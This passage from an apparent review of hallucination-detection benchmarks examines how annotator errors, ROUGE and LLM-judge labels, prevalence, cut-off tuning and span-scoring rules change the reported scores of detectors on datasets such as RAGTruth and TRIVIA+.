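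RAGTruth's annotators clearly missed many small errors. They may have missed hallucinations in 40% of the answers they passed, or in considerably fewer, depending on how many of the new spans a neutral reader would accept.

### What a missed error does to a score

When a detector finds a hallucination that the annotators missed, the benchmark counts it as a false positive. Suppose a benchmark labels 30 of 100 answers as hallucinated and the other 70 as clean, but 10 of those 70 contain a hallucination that the annotators missed. Detectors A and B both flag 24 of the 30 labelled hallucinations and 3 of the 60 answers that are clean. A also flags 8 of the 10 missed hallucinations, and B flags none of them.

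| | A, original labels | A, corrected labels | B, original labels | B, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 24 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| False positives | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| False negatives | 6 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

On the original labels B looks clearly better, because it overlooks the same errors as the annotators. On the corrected labels A is better.

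Errors that annotators miss can also affect detectors trained on their labels. LettuceDetect, a classifier fine-tuned on RAGTruth, is rarely wrong when it flags an answer under the new labels, with a precision of 0.91 on RAGTruth-Enhance and 0.92 on RAGTruth++. But it flags only 55% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth-Enhance and 23% of those in RAGTruth++. It may have learned from the original annotations to ignore small errors. Yu and colleagues' own detector, which splits an answer into claims and has an LLM check each one, flags 92% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth-Enhance and 72% in RAGTruth++.

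Label errors also limit how high any detector can score. If 11% of TRIVIA+'s labels were wrong, as with the agreed labels at the end of training, a perfect detector would score 89% accuracy. The best detector Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ reached 76%. They describe the gap between current detectors and the best achievable performance as large, and it probably is, but label errors may account for some of the distance to 100%.

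Chen and colleagues also measured how annotators' mistakes affect scores by replacing 15% of TRIVIA+'s test labels. When they flipped labels at random, their LLM judge's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.61. When they used labels from outvoted annotators instead, it fell only to between 0.65 and 0.68, depending on how they chose those labels. They suggest that annotators go wrong on difficult items, where detectors make mistakes in both directions that partly cancel out. This is somewhat reassuring about scattered errors, but not about RAGTruth's missed hallucinations, which are all errors in the same direction.

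### Audits of other datasets

In 2024, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked four datasets from TRUE, a collection for testing whether one text is consistent with another. They took 160 items from each, had four LLMs label them, and re-examined the items on which the models together disagreed with the original label. Two of the authors did this without seeing either label. The error rates were:

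| Dataset | Task | Labels found wrong | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarization | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The lower bounds allow for the small samples. They don't allow for errors that the models shared with the original annotators, which nobody re-examined.

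The second audit, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,749 statements from 14 datasets, including 100 from RAGTruth. Four LLMs judged each statement against its document, and the researchers kept the cases where at least one LLM disagreed with the original label. Other models then filtered out poorly argued verdicts, which left 344 cases for the researchers to read, at about four minutes each. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all statements) and 159 ambiguous statements (9.1%). In the remaining 68 cases, the LLM's verdict was wrong.

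In both audits, human reviewers often disagreed with the model. They found the original label wrong in about 46% of the disagreements in TRUE and 34% of the 344 cases in *Verifying the Verifiers*. This makes it more surprising that every flagged answer in RAGTruth-Enhance would need a change.

Many of the errors were also the opposite of those in RAGTruth-Enhance, with supported statements labelled as unsupported. One item from BEGIN gives a text about Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016 and the statement "She is the nominee in 2016". The original label was "inconsistent", although the text supports the statement. *Verifying the Verifiers* removed the ambiguous items, yet the number of supported statements still rose from 872 to 897, so it must have changed more labels from unsupported to supported than the reverse. The number of supported RAGTruth statements stayed at 50. That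 seems hard to reconcile with RAGTruth-Enhance, but a single statement has fewer chances to contain an error than a whole answer, and 50 is a small sample.

In both audits, correcting the labels changed the ranking of detectors. In the TRUE study, GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier trained on the original kind of label, fell from second to eighth out of nine. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the fine-tuned model MiniCheck fell from second to fifth.

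However, these corrections were bound to favour LLMs. The reviewers only looked at labels that conflicted with LLM verdicts, so a correction could only bring the labels closer to an LLM's verdict. Seo, Han and colleagues did not rank the four models they had used for the search, which helps, but other LLMs are likely to give some of the same verdicts. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of labels that did not conflict with any model's verdict.

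### Mistakes and disputes

Annotators can resolve some disagreements by discussing them. The two reviewers in the TRUE study agreed on 75.7% of items before discussion and 93.2% afterwards. In most of the cases they resolved, one of them had probably overlooked or misread something. "100 passengers and 5 crew" is a mistake of this kind, because few people would defend it after seeing the sum.

Other disagreements remain because the readers have understood the text equally well and draw the line in different places. Seo, Han and colleagues sorted their ambiguous items by the main source of doubt:

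- *Context (38%).* The document leaves something out or only hints at it. It might give a person's surname, for example, when the statement has the full name.
- *Language (30%).* A word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning.
- *Knowledge (20%).* The statement follows from the document only for a reader who knows something else. One item depends on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.
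- *Numbers (10%).* The document has 1000.3 and the statement 1000, and it isn't clear that the difference matters.

The spans added in RAGTruth-Enhance probably include both mistakes and disputes. Wrong figures and substituted names, which make up about a third of them, are mostly easy to settle. Generalizations and inferences make up 56%, and more of these depend on the reader. For example, a context that describes Turkey as the easiest way into Syria doesn't strictly say that it is a "common route", but a reasonable annotator could accept the claim. Yu and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5% of the cases they reviewed remained unresolved, but two co-authors who agree on a strict rule will have fewer disputes than two strangers.

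Experts also disagree with each other. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts reviewing the same suspicious section disagreed 19% of the time about whether it contained an error. Professional fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, disagreed 33% of the time. Cecil and Freedman therefore advise against treating any single judgement as definitive.

A benchmark with only two labels has to count each disputed case as either hallucinated or not. FaithBench, by Bao and colleagues, also has the label "questionable", for spans that some readers would call hallucinated and others would not, and "benign", for acceptable additions. Annotators can therefore record doubt about whether a span is a hallucination separately from whether it does any harm.

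For about one summary in ten, the verdict depends entirely on how one treats questionable spans, and for another one in ten it depends on benign ones. Such cases are probably less common in summaries that weren't selected for difficulty. Users of the benchmark can count these spans as hallucinations or not and see whether a detector's score changes. Annotators can still disagree about whether a span is questionable.

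RAGTruth offers a similar choice, but only for claims that may be true and for "null" values, which have their own tags. The TRIVIA+ guidelines settle disputes by having annotators choose "Contradicted" over the other labels, and "Not Mentioned" over "Supported", when several seem to fit equally well. A doubtful sentence therefore counts as hallucinated, and a detector that marks it as supported loses recall.

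## What happens when a program or a language model assigns the labels?

Human labels are expensive, and people still miss errors, so many researchers have a program or a language model label the answers instead. But a detector may make the same mistakes as the labeller, and the benchmark then counts those mistakes as correct.

### Labels from word overlap

The cheapest method compares each answer with a short reference answer from the dataset. Many question-answering studies assign labels directly from ROUGE scores, which measure shared wording. Chen and colleagues used ROUGE only to choose which answers to send to annotators.

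The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has L words, the answer m and the reference n, then precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and the score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2L / (m + n)

A common rule labels an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3. Suppose a question asks when the Battle of Gettysburg took place, and the reference is "July 1863":

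| Answer | Words | Shared words | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1863 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | clean |
| The Battle of Gettysburg took place in July 1863, during the American Civil War. | 14 | 2 | 0.25 | hallucinated |
| July 1864 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | clean |

The second answer is right but fails because it is a full sentence. The third is wrong but passes because it has the right month. With a two-word reference, no answer of 12 words or more can pass, however accurate.

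ROUGE also doesn't use the context, so in RAG it can fail a fully supported answer and pass one that repeats the reference but adds a short unsupported detail.

### Replacing ROUGE labels with a judge's

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much ROUGE labels affect detectors' scores. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer about 11,600 questions from the NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD datasets. They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L and the 0.3 rule, and once by having GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was correct.

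To find out which labels were better, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. ROUGE and the judge each labeled 96% of the answers that people considered wrong as hallucinated. But people disagreed with 60% of ROUGE's "hallucinated" labels, compared with 26% of the judge's. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods conflicted, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary answers. Across all three datasets, the judge agreed with 73% of ROUGE's "hallucinated" labels for Llama and 63% for Mistral.

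In the paper's human check, ROUGE failed many right answers and passed few wrong ones. This is mostly the opposite of the fault described in the paper's discussion, that overlap measures reward fluent but incorrect answers. BLEU, BERTScore, SummaC and UniEval all agreed with the judge less well than ROUGE did, as measured by AUROC.

They then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. Four of them work as follows:

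- *Perplexity* rises with the average −log p of the answer's tokens.
- *Semantic entropy* groups ten sampled answers by meaning, and is high when they spread over many groups.
- *Eigenscore* measures how much the model's internal representations vary across the samples.
- *eRank* estimates how many independent dimensions the representations take up.

These are their AUROCs, averaged over the three datasets:

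| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

All six detectors scored lower on Mistral's answers when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's. The largest drop was on NQ-Open, where perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 and Eigenscore's fell from 0.873 to 0.669. The paper reports these drops as 45.9% and 30.4% because it divides by the lower score, but they are 31% and 23% of the original scores. Even so, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. On Llama's answers, three of the six detectors scored slightly or moderately higher with the judge's labels, so ROUGE doesn't inflate every score.

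Answer length explains part of the inflation. Eigenscore correlates with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's correlations are nearly as high. ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong, so a detector score that rises with length will agree with its labels. When the researchers put five example answers in the prompt to show the expected format, the gap between eRank's two scores for Llama shrank from 0.13 to 0.03.

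Length explains the result for perplexity less well. For Mistral, perplexity correlates negatively with answer length (−0.42), so longer answers look less suspicious. That should have lowered perplexity's score on labels that penalise length, yet it scored 0.852 on NQ-Open. The paper doesn't explain this.

In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers without changing their content. With four repetitions, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Under the formula, repetition can change the labels. A six-word answer that contains "July 1863" scores 0.50 and passes, but the same six words written twice score 0.29 and fail.

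### Rules that use only length

The researchers also tested three rules that ignore what the answers say. One scores an answer by its length, another by the average length of several samples, and the third by how much the samples vary in length. Here are the average AUROCs with the judge's labels and example answers in the prompt:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
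| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Mistral's answers, average length beats every detector except semantic entropy. On Llama's answers, variation in length does slightly better than Eigenscore. Semantic entropy has a higher average than the length rules for both models, so the paper's claim that length rules can match or exceed it is true only on some individual datasets. No single length rule is best for both models, because variation in length is the best of the three for Llama and the worst for Mistral.

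The judge assigned these labels, so the results don't depend on ROUGE's bias against long answers. Wrong answers do seem to have been longer, but the difference depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked for concise answers, the wrong ones were on average more than twice as long as the right ones. When they asked for long answers, the average lengths were almost the same, so a length rule would not have told right from wrong. Accuracy also fell from 70% to 60%, perhaps because a longer answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

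None of the detector tests supplied a context. Even the SQuAD questions came without their passages, so the models answered from memory, and wrong answers and refusals counted as "hallucinations". In a side experiment, the researchers put a short paragraph containing the right answer and misleading details before each TriviaQA question. Wrong answers were again longer than right ones, but the researchers measured only length and accuracy and didn't run the detectors.

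The study is therefore good evidence that ROUGE labels can inflate detector scores for short answers from memory. It doesn't show how much they inflate scores in RAG. It also gives no reason to doubt results on RAGTruth's human labels, where length predicts hallucination in only one of the three tasks.

### A judge that shares the labeller's mistakes

An LLM judge can recognise a right answer in different words, which ROUGE often can't, but its labels can be unfair to other kinds of detector. Chen and colleagues tested this on TRIVIA+ by having a commercial language model label the answers from the context, without a reference answer. Its labels matched the human ones 74.9% of the time.

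They then scored detectors against the human labels, the model's labels, and a copy of the human labels with 15% flipped at random. In the table below, the prompt for the "judge with examples" includes three answers that a judge had misclassified. An automatic tool rewrote that prompt for the "judge with optimised prompt".

| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, model labels | F1, random flips | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, model labels |
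|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 | 0.738 | 0.930 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 | 0.718 | 0.913 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 | 0.727 | 0.685 |

The four detectors score nearly the same against the human labels, but against the model's labels the judge with examples appears excellent and far better than the fine-tuned classifier.

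This is probably because the labeller and this judge are almost the same system. The paper doesn't name the labelling model, but its accuracy exactly matches that of the plain judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the paper gives no score for the plain judge on these labels. Adding three examples to the prompt evidently changed few of the judge's verdicts, so the F1 of 0.929 mostly measures the judge's agreement with itself.

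The accuracies reveal how many mistakes the two share. Compared with the human labels, the judge with examples is wrong on 26.2% of the answers and the labeller on 25.1%, but they disagree with each other on only 7.0%. Since there are only two possible verdicts, they agree whenever both are wrong, so the share of answers on which both are wrong is

(26.2 + 25.1 − 7.0) / 2 = 22%.

If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only about 7% of the answers, and the judge's measured accuracy would be 62% instead of 93%.

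Random flips, by contrast, are unrelated to a detector's mistakes, so they lower every F1 in the table.

Some of the increase in F1 on the model's labels occurs because the model labels more answers as hallucinated. The plain judge's published precision and recall imply that it marks about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% in the human labels. For a detector that flags every answer, that difference alone would raise F1 from 0.52 to 0.64. It probably also explains why the fine-tuned Mistral-7B has a higher F1 on the model's labels even though its accuracy is lower. Only the two judges are more accurate on the model's labels than on the human ones.

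### Training on imperfect labels

Errors in the training labels did less damage. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several versions of the training labels and tested each resulting detector on human labels:

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Language model | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| All dissenting labels from selected annotators | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 0.632 | 0.684 |
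| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |

The paper's introduction says that label errors tied to particular answers, as opposed to random ones, significantly hinder detection. But its results section reports no significant difference between the two kinds, and the table supports that finding. The detector trained on randomly flipped labels had the lowest F1 but the highest accuracy, slightly above that of the detector trained on the human labels. The test set has only 645 answers, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

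Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of text classification in which the language model BERT performed well despite random label errors but poorly with realistic ones. The claim in the introduction may therefore be true of some classifiers, but the experiment on TRIVIA+ doesn't show that it is true of hallucination detectors.

The error rates also differed. The paper gives 15% for every set of altered labels, but the language model's labels were wrong on about 25% of the answers and still reduced F1 by only 0.02. On this evidence, a builder who can afford only a few human labels should use them for the test set.

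Detectors that need few examples were even less sensitive. The judge with examples scored between 0.685 and 0.692 whichever version of the labels its three examples came from. (Chen and colleagues didn't test it with the language model's labels.)

### The case for model labels

The strongest reason to use model labels is that people have labeled so few answers. RAGTruth's answers come from 2023 models, so anyone who wants to test a detector on a newer model must label new answers.

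In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) needed labeled answers from six models for a detector that uses attention patterns and is meant to work on models it wasn't trained on. RAGTruth had human labels for three of the six. For the other three (Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), they generated answers to RAGTruth's prompts and had Qwen2.5-32B mark the unsupported or contradicted spans.

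Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked ten answers for each combination of model and task, 90 answers in all, with 220 marked spans. The most common error was marking content as hallucinated when the context supported it, especially in answers to questions and in business descriptions. Clear cases of missed hallucinations were rare. They conclude that the labels are accurate enough for training.

The check is useful but not very strict. They took the first ten test answers each time, not a random sample, and they could see the judge's explanations, which may have made its labels more persuasive. They also report that all 220 spans matched the answer text exactly, but this is not evidence that the labels are accurate, because their procedure had already discarded any span that didn't match.

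They used the labels for testing as well as training. The better version of their detector averages an AUROC of 0.73 on the three models with human labels and 0.66 on the three with Qwen's. Its lead over a simple measure based on token probabilities shrinks from 0.14 to 0.05. Label errors could partly explain both drops, because a detector that uses attention patterns is probably less likely than an LLM judge to share Qwen's mistakes. But the answers also come from different models, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

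A labeller is more trustworthy if it has information that the detectors lack. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label answers from 17 datasets. The labelling prompt includes reference answers, any context and, where available, known wrong answers. Detectors don't get the reference answers, so even a judge built on GPT-4o-mini would be doing a different task from the labeller, whereas on TRIVIA+ the judge repeated the labeller's task.

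*The Illusion of Progress* had humans check GPT-4o-mini's labels only on answers to short factual questions. Labelling a summary is a different problem because a reference summary can't contain every detail the source supports.

Using one labeller for every dataset makes results easier to compare across tasks, but harder to compare with earlier work. *OpenHalDet* includes RAGTruth, apparently with new answers from Llama and Qwen models and GPT-4o-mini's labels in place of the human ones. If so, a detector's scores on this version and on the original come from two different benchmarks. *OpenHalDet* also leaves out refusals, while *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations.

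HalluRAG, which GPT-4o labelled sentence by sentence, offers a more indirect check. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) reports that its detector reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on Mistral-7B's answers in HalluRAG and 0.92 on those of two Llama-2 models. On RAGTruth, the detector scores between 0.76 and 0.86 for the same three models.

A score of 0.99 would be impossible if many of GPT-4o's labels were random mistakes. If 15% of the answers were hallucinated and 10% of the labels were flipped at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.80. GPT-4o must therefore have labelled Mistral's answers very consistently.

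Consistent labels can still be systematically wrong, and the high score may also come partly from how HalluRAG was built. The detector compares the model's predictions with the supplied documents to its predictions with random ones. If the swap makes little difference, the detector rates the answer as more likely to be hallucinated. HalluRAG pairs some questions with irrelevant passages, and replacing one irrelevant passage with another should change little. The detector may therefore be partly detecting prompts that lack a useful passage. Scoring it only on answers to prompts with a relevant passage would show how much of the 0.99 score depends on this.

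## How do prevalence, thresholds and span rules change the reported score?

Even with perfect labels, the same detector can get very different scores depending on what share of the benchmark's answers are hallucinated, where the researchers set the detector's cut-off, and whether they score whole answers or marked spans.

### The score for flagging everything

A detector that calls every answer hallucinated is a useful baseline for F1. If a share p of the answers is hallucinated, this detector catches all of them, so its recall is 1. A share p of its flags is right, so its precision is p. Its F1 is therefore

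F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p).

That comes to 0.18 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.67 at 50%. The table below compares this baseline with the LLM judge that Chen and colleagues ran on four datasets. One dataset, Dolly, is a small benchmark with answers from seven models.

| Dataset | Prevalence | F1, flag everything | F1, LLM judge | Difference | AUROC, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
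| HaluEval | 50% | 0.667 | 0.825 | 0.158 | 0.815 |
| Dolly | 44.5% | 0.616 | 0.651 | 0.035 | 0.692 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.519 | 0.694 | 0.175 | 0.766 |
| RAGTruth questions | about 18% | about 0.30 | 0.617 | about 0.31 | 0.825 |

The judge's F1 is lowest on RAGTruth, but that is also where it most exceeds the baseline of flagging everything. On Dolly its F1 is higher but barely above that baseline. The AUROCs support this comparison, since the highest is on RAGTruth and the lowest is on Dolly.

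The difference from the baseline isn't a perfect measure either, because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement. On both HaluEval and RAGTruth, the judge's score is a little under halfway from the baseline to a perfect 1.

Chen and colleagues don't give the prevalence of the RAGTruth test set, but it can be calculated from the judge's recall (0.856), precision (0.482) and accuracy (0.806). For every 100 hallucinated answers, the judge misses about 14 and wrongly flags about 92 clean ones, for a total of about 106 mistakes. Since it is wrong on 19.4% of all answers, the prevalence must be 0.194 / 1.06, or about 18%. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) counts 160 hallucinated answers among the 900 test answers to questions, which matches this estimate. It also counts 579 hallucinated business descriptions and 204 hallucinated news summaries, each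 out of 900.

With these counts, the baseline can be added to the results that Niu and colleagues published with RAGTruth (F1 in %):

| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 30.2 | 78.3 | 37.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 30.8 | 77.4 | 37.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 43.7 | 74.8 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 |

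(GPT-4-turbo's score on questions may be a misprint, because its published precision and recall give 48.6.)

GPT-3.5-turbo scores within one percentage point of the baseline on every task. On business descriptions, GPT-4-turbo matches the baseline exactly. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the prevalence, so it flagged all 900 descriptions, as the baseline does. Its much higher F1 score on business descriptions than on answers to questions therefore doesn't show that it is better at checking them, since its verdicts don't distinguish descriptions with hallucinations from those without.

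Prevalence can also vary within one dataset, depending on which models' answers researchers include. Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP, the detector based on attention and feed-forward layers, on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B as its model. Its F1 was 0.717 on Llama-2-7B's own answers and 0.630 on the answers of all six models, while its AUROC was similar, at 0.747 and 0.737. About half of Llama-2-7B's test answers are hallucinated, compared with 35% overall, so the baseline F1 from flagging every answer is 0.67 for Llama-2-7B and 0.52 for all six models. ReDeEP therefore beats the baseline by about 0.05 on Llama-2-7B's answers and 0.11 on the full set, even though its F1 is lower on the full set.

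### When hallucinations are rare

Benchmarks usually contain more hallucinations than a good RAG system produces, partly because builders select for them. Suppose a company uses the TRIVIA+ judge on a service where 5% of answers are hallucinated, close to GPT-4's rate of about 4% on RAGTruth's questions. The judge's recall on TRIVIA+ is 0.82, and its recall and AUROC imply a false-positive rate of about 0.29.

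Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are hallucinated, and the judge catches 41. It also flags about 275 of the 950 clean ones. Someone who reviews all 316 flagged answers will find a hallucination in 13% of them, whereas on TRIVIA+ the figure was 60%. In general, with prevalence p, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1, flag everything |
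|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 35% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The judge's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 3%, a tenth of its current level, to keep precision at 0.60 on the service with 5% prevalence without losing recall.

This calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when prevalence changes, but either may change. A service with few hallucinations probably uses a stronger model, whose remaining errors could be subtler, so recall could fall. The false-positive rate could fall too, because the clean answers in TRIVIA+ are all worded unusually compared with the reference answers, and ordinary clean answers may be easier to recognise. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses the same problem for deepfake defences, recommends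 measuring false alarms on the service's own harmless traffic and reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula in a different field. Their detector looks for economic announcements by scanning stock-index futures for sudden price moves, and official calendars show which candidates are real. Its precision was 100% on the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, when every candidate was real, and 91% on the first Fridays of each month, when 82% of candidates were real. On a broader set of business days, where only 10.5% of candidates were real, precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7%, while averaging the two earlier precision figures would have given 95.5%.

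That prediction makes the formula look slightly too accurate, because it used the detector's actual recall on the broader set, which a new user wouldn't know. The counts imply that recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates but only about 66% on the business days. With the average recall from the two easier sets, the formula gives about 20%, which is still close. The assumption of fixed rates was wrong here, but the resulting error was small compared with the effect of prevalence.

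*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations written by language models, reports a similar result on a task closer to hallucination detection. If 2% of citations are hallucinated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are right. The formula implies that GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag a hallucinated citation as a genuine one. *HALLMARK* also reports that prevalence changes the tools' precision but not their ranking.

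Prevalence doesn't change how detectors rank by precision, because that ranking depends only on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, but it can change how they rank by F1. On TRIVIA+, the judge has a higher F1 than SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.694 against 0.675). SelfCheckGPT catches fewer hallucinations (73%) but flags fewer clean answers (about 23%). If both detectors kept the same rates at a prevalence of 5%, SelfCheckGPT would have the higher F1 (0.24 against 0.22). The order changes at a prevalence of about 20%.

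### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, which makes it better than F1 for comparing results across datasets. For the same reason, a user can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect. The judge's AUROC would be 0.766 on both TRIVIA+ and the 5% service.

For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC gives recall and the false-positive rate equal weight. A hypothetical second judge that catches 56% of hallucinations and flags 2.8% of clean answers would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.56 − 0.028) / 2 = 0.766, the same as the first judge's. On the 5% service, though, about half of its flags would be right, compared with 13% of the first judge's. When hallucinations are rare, a detector needs to perform well at a very low false-positive rate, but AUROC also counts its performance at rates too high to tolerate.

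Chen and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves. This area does depend on prevalence. On TRIVIA+, the judge scores 0.742, far ahead of the fine-tuned Mistral-7B at 0.632 and SelfCheckGPT at 0.617.

But the judge's lead comes from how the area was calculated. A yes-or-no judge has no cut-off to move, so it gives only one point on the precision-recall curve, at recall 0.821 and precision 0.601. Joining that point by straight lines to precision 1 at recall 0 and to the prevalence at recall 1 gives exactly the published area of 0.742. Along the first line, precision falls from 1 to 0.601, but the judge can't reach precision above 0.601 because it doesn't rank the answers it flags. If a user read those answers in random order, precision would stay near 0.601 and the area would be about 0.57, lower than for both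 other detectors.

### Choosing the cut-off

Calculating F1 for a detector that outputs scores requires a cut-off, and researchers often choose the one that makes F1 highest. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if the scores are accurate probabilities, this cut-off is half the best F1 the detector can reach. To maximize F1, a detector whose best F1 is 0.6 should therefore flag every answer with at least a 30% chance of being hallucinated, including many that are more likely to be clean.

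Lipton and colleagues also prove that a detector with no information gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. SelfCheckGPT came close to doing this on RAGTruth's questions. With a small GPT-4 model as its sampler, its AUROC was 0.584, and the threshold with the highest F1 flagged about 80% of the answers. That F1 was 0.342, slightly above the F1 from flagging every answer, but only 36% of the verdicts were right, compared with the 82% that would have been right if the detector had flagged nothing.

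Choosing the cut-off on the same answers used for the final score makes a detector look better than it is. In the ten-answer example at the start, a cut-off of 0.5 gave an F1 of 0.67. Raising it to 0.58 gives 0.75, because the clean answer E, which scored 0.55, is no longer flagged. That gain depends on where E happened to fall, and the next ten answers may be different. Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse" and show that F1 is especially prone to it when positive cases are rare.

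Chen and colleagues chose cut-offs in this way for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, and acknowledge that the F1 scores may be optimistic. They say the comparison is fair because they applied the same strategy to every method. But their judges answer only yes or no and have no cut-off to adjust, so tuning cut-offs could only help the other two methods. The judge's lead over them on TRIVIA+ is probably a little larger than reported.

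They used the test set because its hallucination rate differed from the validation set's. The rates also differ in RAGTruth, where 31.0% of the answers to questions are hallucinated in the training data and 17.8% in the test set. A cut-off tuned at the higher rate will usually be too low at the lower one. But anyone who puts a detector into service faces the same change in prevalence, usually without labels to adjust with. A score from a fixed cut-off, chosen on separate data, reflects any performance lost to that mismatch.

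### From sentences and spans to whole answers

Many detectors check one sentence or span at a time, so researchers need a rule for combining the results into a verdict on the whole answer. They usually use the strictest-label rule, which counts an answer as unsupported if any sentence or span in it is unsupported. The labels of TRIVIA+ and RAGTruth follow this rule. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, applied it to the output of LettuceDetect, counting an answer as faithful only if the detector flagged no span in it.

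Longer answers fail this rule more often, but the effect is weaker than if errors were scattered at random. Llama-2-7B's 989 answers to RAGTruth's questions contain 1,010 marked spans. If these were scattered at random, 64% of the answers would contain at least one. Only 52% do, because many answers contain several.

The strictest-label rule can also make a detector that seems accurate on single sentences raise many false alarms on long answers. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of supported sentences, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 9% of fully supported three-sentence answers and 26% of fully supported ten-sentence answers.

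Averaging the sentence scores avoids this but can hide a real error. Suppose a ten-sentence answer has one sentence with a score of 0.9 and nine with 0.1. Its average is 0.18, so it looks safer than a three-sentence answer in which every sentence scores 0.4. Ranking the answers by their highest sentence score reverses the order.

The choice of unit can change which language model appears to hallucinate more. In RAGTruth's business descriptions, GPT-4 has fewer marked spans than GPT-3.5 (354 versus 384) but more hallucinated answers (290 versus 272). Chen and colleagues say they will release TRIVIA+'s sentence labels so that others can try different rules for combining them into a label for the whole answer. Under a majority vote, their answer about the Battle of Gettysburg would count as clean because two of its three sentences are supported.

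### Scoring the spans themselves

Scoring spans directly avoids the need for an answer-level rule, but it requires a rule for how closely a flagged span has to match the annotators' span. Niu and colleagues measured the overlap in characters, as did *LettuceDetect* (2025). On this measure, Niu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2-13B has an F1 of 52.7%, compared with 78.7% for whole answers.

Belikova and Rykov compared several ways of scoring spans and proposed one of their own, Span Coverage F1. It has two parts:

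- Precision is the share of the detector's spans that lie entirely inside an annotated span.
- Recall is the share of annotated spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans.

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It allows for cases where the annotators marked a whole phrase and the detector flagged only the incorrect word within it.

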